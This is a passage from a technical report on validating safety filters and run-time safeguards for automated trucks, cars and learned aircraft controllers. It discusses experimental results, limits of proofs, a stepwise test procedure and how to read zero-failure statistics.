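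Under the UN rules, simulation is one of three sources of evidence, alongside track tests and real-road driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, adds that authorities may require audits or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an amendment, proposed two weeks before the June vote, that required manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. According to a European Commission note on the draft UN regulation, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, but these tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

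A list of the J-turn simulator's limitations would have to include sideways force and roll, so an assessor could not use the simulator to confirm a claim about rollovers. An engineer who had compared a braking simulator with the car only on dry asphalt would need further measurements before using the simulator for wet roads.

The rules largely leave manufacturers to argue how accurate a simulation must be. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after the sale than on fixed test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). A manufacturer that has measured its simulation gap and repeated its proof with the gap treated as a disturbance would have a strong argument. But a few plots of simulation results matching vehicle data might also satisfy an assessor, depending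 on how strictly the assessor interprets "credible".

In October 2026, the Commission presented an outlook (collected by GlobalAutoRegs) on the credibility and testing provisions that need further attention. At the same session, Japan proposed a process for deciding whether driving systems that consist of a single neural network need their own requirements. Its reasons included the difficulty of reproducing such a network's behaviour and of finding the cause of an accident.

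## Safety guarantees tested on full-size vehicles

Since 2022, researchers have tested safety filters on a nine-tonne truck and on electric cars at the limit of tyre grip. In all the tests, a human driver or a conventional controller proposed the inputs. The results matter for learned controllers too, because a filter's guarantee does not depend on what proposes the inputs. Learned controllers have also flown full-size aircraft, protected mainly by fixed limits and human pilots.

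### A filter that worked in simulation and failed on a truck

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports tests on a heavy truck without a trailer. A cruise controller followed another vehicle at 16 m/s, and a barrier-function filter had to keep a minimum distance when that vehicle braked hard. This minimum was about 21.5 m when both vehicles were moving at 16 m/s and 2 m when both were stopped. The researchers fed the truck's computer a recording of the leader's motion so that the leader would be the same in every run.

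The filter kept the distance in simulation but consistently failed to do so on the truck. The engine and brakes responded late, so the actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². When the researchers added the recorded differences to the simulation, it reproduced the failures.

They then treated the difference as a disturbance with a bound of $\delta = 4.5$ m/s² and made the filter stricter. Let $s$ be the rate at which the margin $h$ changes per unit of acceleration. The new condition requires the margin's predicted rate of change to be at least $-\gamma h + s^2/\varepsilon$. The disturbance can lower the actual rate by at most $s\delta$, so

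$$\dot h \ \ge\ -\gamma h + \frac{s^2}{\varepsilon} - s\delta \ \ge\ -\gamma h - \frac{\varepsilon\delta^2}{4},$$

because $s^2/\varepsilon - s\delta$ is smallest at $s = \varepsilon\delta/2$. The margin therefore cannot fall below $-\varepsilon\delta^2/(4\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ per second and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is −25 m, which is useless. The researchers improved it by letting $\varepsilon$ shrink as the truck gets closer, so that the extra braking grows where it matters most. They tried nine settings, with three runs each. The table shows four of them.

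| $\varepsilon$ | Guaranteed margin | Smallest measured margin | Extra following distance at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| 4 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| $0.5\,e^{0.4h}$ | −4.4 m | 0.35 m | 4.7 m |
| $0.5\,e^{0.5h}$ | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

Five of the nine settings kept the minimum distance in all three runs, but in steady driving they left a gap longer than the 25 m target. The most cautious setting left a gap twice the target. The setting with the strongest guarantee had the worst measured margin of all nine, so a certifier cannot choose between settings from the theorem alone.

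Even the strongest guarantee does not rule out a collision, because it lets the truck come 3.8 m closer than the minimum distance, which is only 2 m at a standstill. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the good results in the third row, which were measured in three runs. The disturbance bound also needs to be measured again after the redesign, because it came from runs with the old filter and a delay causes larger differences when the braking is sharper.

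### What filtering cost on a track and a highway

Alan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, measured how a filter affected energy use on the same model of truck. One controller planned an energy-saving speed based on the known hills, and another kept a distance from the vehicle in front. The truck followed whichever controller commanded the lower acceleration. A human driver steered throughout, and an operator could return control of the pedals to the driver at any time.

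On a closed 3 km loop, the truck completed eight to ten runs per set-up behind a recorded leader without a collision. With the filter, it used 18% less energy than with the distance-keeping controller alone. The energy-saving controller alone, which ignored other vehicles, saved 23%, so responding to traffic raised energy use by about 6%. Results with a live leader were similar.

The team then drove on Interstate 75 among ordinary traffic, with a planned speed between 25 and 32 m/s. The distance-keeping controllers took over in three places, once because of a car outside the experiment. The filtered run used 4.3% less energy than a run with distance-keeping alone and took 583 seconds instead of 577. It also used slightly less energy than the energy-saving controller by itself, so any extra energy used by filtering was too small to detect in single runs. In denser traffic, the filter would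 have intervened more often.

These runs test the switching arrangement but not a certificate, because Alan and colleagues did not prove that their distance-keeping controller satisfies the barrier condition with the settings they used. They chose the controller because it had been safe in earlier experiments.

### Drifting and racing with a human driver

In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025), a driver drifted a custom-built electric car in circles and figures of eight on a skidpad, a large paved test area. The filter's safe set is an ellipse in the plane of sideslip and rate of turn, inside which the car should still be able to recover from a slide. Near the edge of the ellipse, the filter countersteered by up to 5.5 radians (315 degrees at the steering wheel) more than the driver did and cut the driving torque by up to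 407 Nm. Dallas and colleagues report no spins but do not give the number of runs.

The test simulated a slippery road on a surface with more grip. A computer coordinated the car's four motors and the steering on both axles to make the car move as a simple vehicle model predicts for a friction coefficient of 0.3, about that of packed snow. The filter relies on a very similar model, so the test covers the sensors, the actuators and the driver's reactions, but not how the filter would cope with tyres on real snow. The filter also had a softened constraint, and it omitted actuator limits because the researchers found the actuators fast enough without them.

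Toyota Research Institute, which had led the drifting tests, tried a learned safety filter on a car of the same design in April 2026. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained a network to approximate the value function for an oval track with turns of 12 m radius and edges 3 m from the centre line. They concentrated the training on runs that barely stay inside the track, which they calculated backwards from its edge.

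A driver then tried to race around the oval. The filter let the car reach 13.5 m/s on the straights and slowed it to 9.7 m/s before the turns. It changed the angle of the front wheels by up to 0.6 radians, out of a range of 0.71, and the car stayed inside the edges. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

In simulation, the new training method cut a small network's failure rate from 66% to 30% after a short training run and to 8% after a longer one. A set with errors of this size can still allow a drive without failures if the driver does not reach the states where the set is wrong.

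Both studies replayed the driver's inputs in a simulation without the filter to show what it had prevented, and the simulated car spun or left the track. This comparison probably overstates the filter's benefit, because the driver chose those inputs in a car that the filter was correcting and would have reacted differently in a car that was starting to spin.

### One learned filter for many tracks and friction levels

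The racing filter is valid for one oval and one level of grip. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu et al., October 2026) trains a single network for many tracks and surfaces. The network approximates the value function of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability for a car model with eight state variables. It receives the car's state and three other inputs that the engineer can change without retraining: the outline of the track for the next 254 m, a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 2.0, and the size of the disturbance to guard against.

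At every step, the filter compares 129 possible inputs, including the driver's proposal, the most extreme inputs, random variations and the output of a learned recovery controller. It predicts the next state for each input and keeps the inputs that meet the discrete-time barrier condition, with the learned value function as the margin and $\gamma = 3$ per second. If the car is already outside the safe set, an input passes only if it brings the car back within one step. The filter applies the passing input closest to the proposal. If none passes, it applies the recovery controller's output, which changes the steering and driving force at their maximum rates. This output was among the 129 candidates, so it has already failed the check. It may be the best input available, but nothing guarantees that it keeps the car on the track. Sahin and colleagues report how often the filter intervened, but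 not how often it used this fallback.

The first tests ran the filter in simulation on 11 track shapes absent from its training. Without the filter, a deliberately badly tuned controller left the track in every run. With the filter and the correct friction coefficient, the controller stayed on the track in all 30 runs at each of six coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. The filter changed 70–78% of the commands. The vehicle's mean speed was within 0.09 m/s of its mean speed with filters trained for the specific track. A filter trained only for a friction coefficient of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in about half of the runs at 1.2 and above.

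A real car does not know the friction of the road exactly, so Sahin and colleagues also gave the filter wrong values.

| True friction | Assumed friction | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.62 | about 90% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 0.82 to 1.02 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.92 | 1.22 | about 90% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

The filter failed when it assumed too little grip as well as when it assumed too much. The braking car, by contrast, is always safer if its designer underestimates the brakes. Sahin and colleagues attribute the failures from underestimating grip to overly conservative commands. A likely mechanism is that a car with more grip than assumed turns more sharply than the filter predicts for the same steering angle. A cautious guess therefore cannot replace a measurement of friction for a car that steers. A variant that guards against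 errors of 10% in either direction also had no violations when its central value was correct, but the ordinary filter already tolerated errors of about that size.

### A professional driver tries to leave the track

The researchers then installed the filter in a full-size electric passenger car and told a professional driver to try to leave a marked oval on a closed skidpad. The car reached 20.8 m/s, and the 99th percentile of its acceleration was 0.99 g, but it stayed inside the oval in every session.

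The filter changed the driver's command 84.1% of the time. It intervened almost always near the edge of the safe set, where it often steered in the opposite direction to the driver. It intervened 15% of the time where the margin was widest.

The car also stayed inside when the filter used friction coefficients of 0.80, 0.85 and 1.00 instead of the measured 0.92. The researchers did not test 0.72 or 1.12, the nearest values at which the simulated car had failed. The filter's intervention rate differed by 23 percentage points between two consecutive drives at 0.85, so a single drive gives a poor estimate of it.

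For the timed laps, a conventional racing controller replaced the driver. It drove ten laps with each of three versions of the network. One had trained on the test site's track shapes, one had never seen them, and one had trained elsewhere and then been adjusted with data from the site. Mean lap times on the oval were 18.43, 18.08 and 17.85 seconds respectively, a spread of 3.1%. On a second, bean-shaped track, the first two versions differed by only 0.08 seconds. Whether the network had trained on the track shapes therefore made little difference to speed. The test did not measure how filtering affected lap times, because every lap used a filter.

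The car counts as "inside" when its centre of gravity is within the edges. The edges were 3.4 m from the centre line, so a car 1.8 m wide and parallel to the edge starts to cross it when the car's centre is 2.5 m from the centre line. The car can have its outer wheels 0.9 m over the edge and still count as inside. The certificate also does not cover rollover or tyre wear. Every session was on dry pavement after at least 24 hours without rain.

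The measurements also contradict the vehicle model. With a friction coefficient of 0.92, the model allows no acceleration above 0.92 g, but the car exceeded that. In the timed laps, the measured and predicted limits differed by up to 3.2 m/s² in one direction, more than a third of the total grip. Sahin and colleagues observe that the car stayed inside despite this mismatch, but they do not work out whether the mismatch was within the disturbance the filter was designed to handle. Their own simulations show that unexpected grip can be dangerous. They call the learned set an "uncertified certificate" and leave its formal verification open. The sessions are good evidence that the filter can control a real car near its limits, but no theorem guarantees the same result on other tracks or other days.

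### Learned controllers in full-size aircraft

In July 2023, agents trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the safeguards. The aircraft's computer clipped each command to a fixed range and switched the agent off if speed or altitude went outside its limits. A remote pilot could also switch the agent off at any time.

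Before the flights, the test team worked through how each command, including a late or missing one, could cause a hazard. They treated the agent as a black box that might do anything. This exposed three gaps:

- The clipping treated each command separately and kept no record of earlier ones, so it could not prevent dangerous combinations or oscillations that grow over time.
- The team could not easily change the limits on speed and altitude, so the only way to test the automatic switch-off was to fly to the real limits.
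- The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control.

A barrier function would close the first gap because it depends on the whole state. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes a monitor that switches from the learned component to a safe alternative, and recommends formally verifying this arrangement. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applies the same principle to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. A collision filter and a geofence would constrain the network, separate limits would apply to the flight envelope, and a safety pilot would be on board.

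Learned agents have also flown mock dogfights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a human-piloted F-16. According to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose encounters, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were 1.1 seconds apart, which leaves a pilot hardly any time to intervene. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same controller.

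A member of the X-62A team told ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, that some results differed from simulation but caused no major problems. DefenseScoop reports that the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights in 2026. These flights show that learned agents can control a fighter aircraft under supervision, but they do not test a safety proof because the safety pilots were the backup.

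### A test procedure

The experiments suggest the following order of work for a certifier with a filter, a proof and a vehicle. The numbers are for the braking car, whose certificate assumes a delay of at most 0.2 seconds and a braking shortfall of at most 1.6 m/s².

1. Measure each assumption separately on an empty track. For the braking car, this means commanding full braking at several speeds, loads and temperatures, and recording the delay and the shortfall. One hard stop would have exposed the truck's delay before anyone tested its filter.

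2. Test the emergency systems at harmless limits. If the automatic switch-off will act at 25 m/s, set it to 10 m/s for a trial. This requires adjustable limits, which the XQ-58A lacked. Check also that the supervisor can see which system is in control.

3. Replace obstacles with virtual ones. The truck followed a recording, and the electric car had only a marked line to cross. An outer geofence can stop a vehicle that leaves the test area, a use that Yu and Scheidegger (2025) propose in *PCARNN–DCBF*, although they tested their own geofence only in simulation.

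4. Start where simulation predicts the widest margin. At 10 m/s and 60 m from the virtual obstacle, the braking car has 50 m to spare. At 20 m/s and 36 m, it has 0.75 m. After each run, compare the measured margin with the predicted one, and reduce the margin further only if the disturbance bound explains the difference.

5. Drive deliberately towards the boundary. A hostile driver is a good start, but a person cannot change commands twenty times a second. A search in simulation can find more damaging inputs, which the vehicle then repeats. Run the learned controller as well, since it may make mistakes that no driver would think of.

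6. Besides slack, computing time and fallbacks, log the proposed and applied inputs, the margin and the measured disturbance. Report ordinary and hostile driving separately, because a rate like 84.1% with a hostile driver does not predict how often the filter would disturb a normal trip. Yu and Scheidegger also measure the rate of false positives, which shows whether a filter intervenes unnecessarily.

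7. Stop as soon as a measured disturbance exceeds its bound, even if the vehicle is far from a violation. Suppose the shortfall reaches 1.8 m/s² in a run that ends 20 m before the obstacle. That adds 1 m to the stopping distance from 20 m/s, so the car would hit the obstacle in the run with 0.75 m to spare. Either enlarge the bound and recompute the safe set, or exclude the conditions that caused the excess. Then return to step 4.

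The seventh step is the easiest to skip because the vehicle has just completed a safe run. In the tests by Sahin and colleagues, an acceleration above the model's limit would have been a reason to pause and compare the mismatch with the assumed disturbance.

### Reading zero violations in a few sessions

With so few runs, the zero-failure bound allows high failure rates.

| Series without a failure | Runs | Highest failure rate compatible with it (95% confidence) |
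|---|---|---|
| Redesigned truck filter, one successful setting | 3 | 63% |
| Truck on the closed loop, one set-up | 8 | 31% |
| Learned filter on the oval, one version of the network | 10 laps | 26% |
| X-62A, if all 21 flights counted | 21 | 13% |
| Learned filter, all timed laps together | 50 laps | 6% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because ten laps in one afternoon share the same tyres, surface and weather, and the truck followed the same recorded leader every time. Spreading the runs over different days and surfaces gives more information than adding laps. The learned filter has no clean runs on wet roads, so its bound there is 100%.

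A certifier can learn more from each run's logs than from the number of runs. A run tests the guarantee where it is most likely to fail if the vehicle comes close to the boundary of the safe set, the filter intervenes, and the disturbance stays within its bound. If the filter never intervenes, the run tests the driver rather than the filter. If the disturbance exceeds its bound but the vehicle stays in the safe set, the proof does not cover that run, and the vehicle may have stayed safe by luck.

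A test run with a safety violation is often more useful than a run without one. The truck's failures helped the researchers find the delay, and three runs per setting were then enough to rule out four of the nine redesigned filters.
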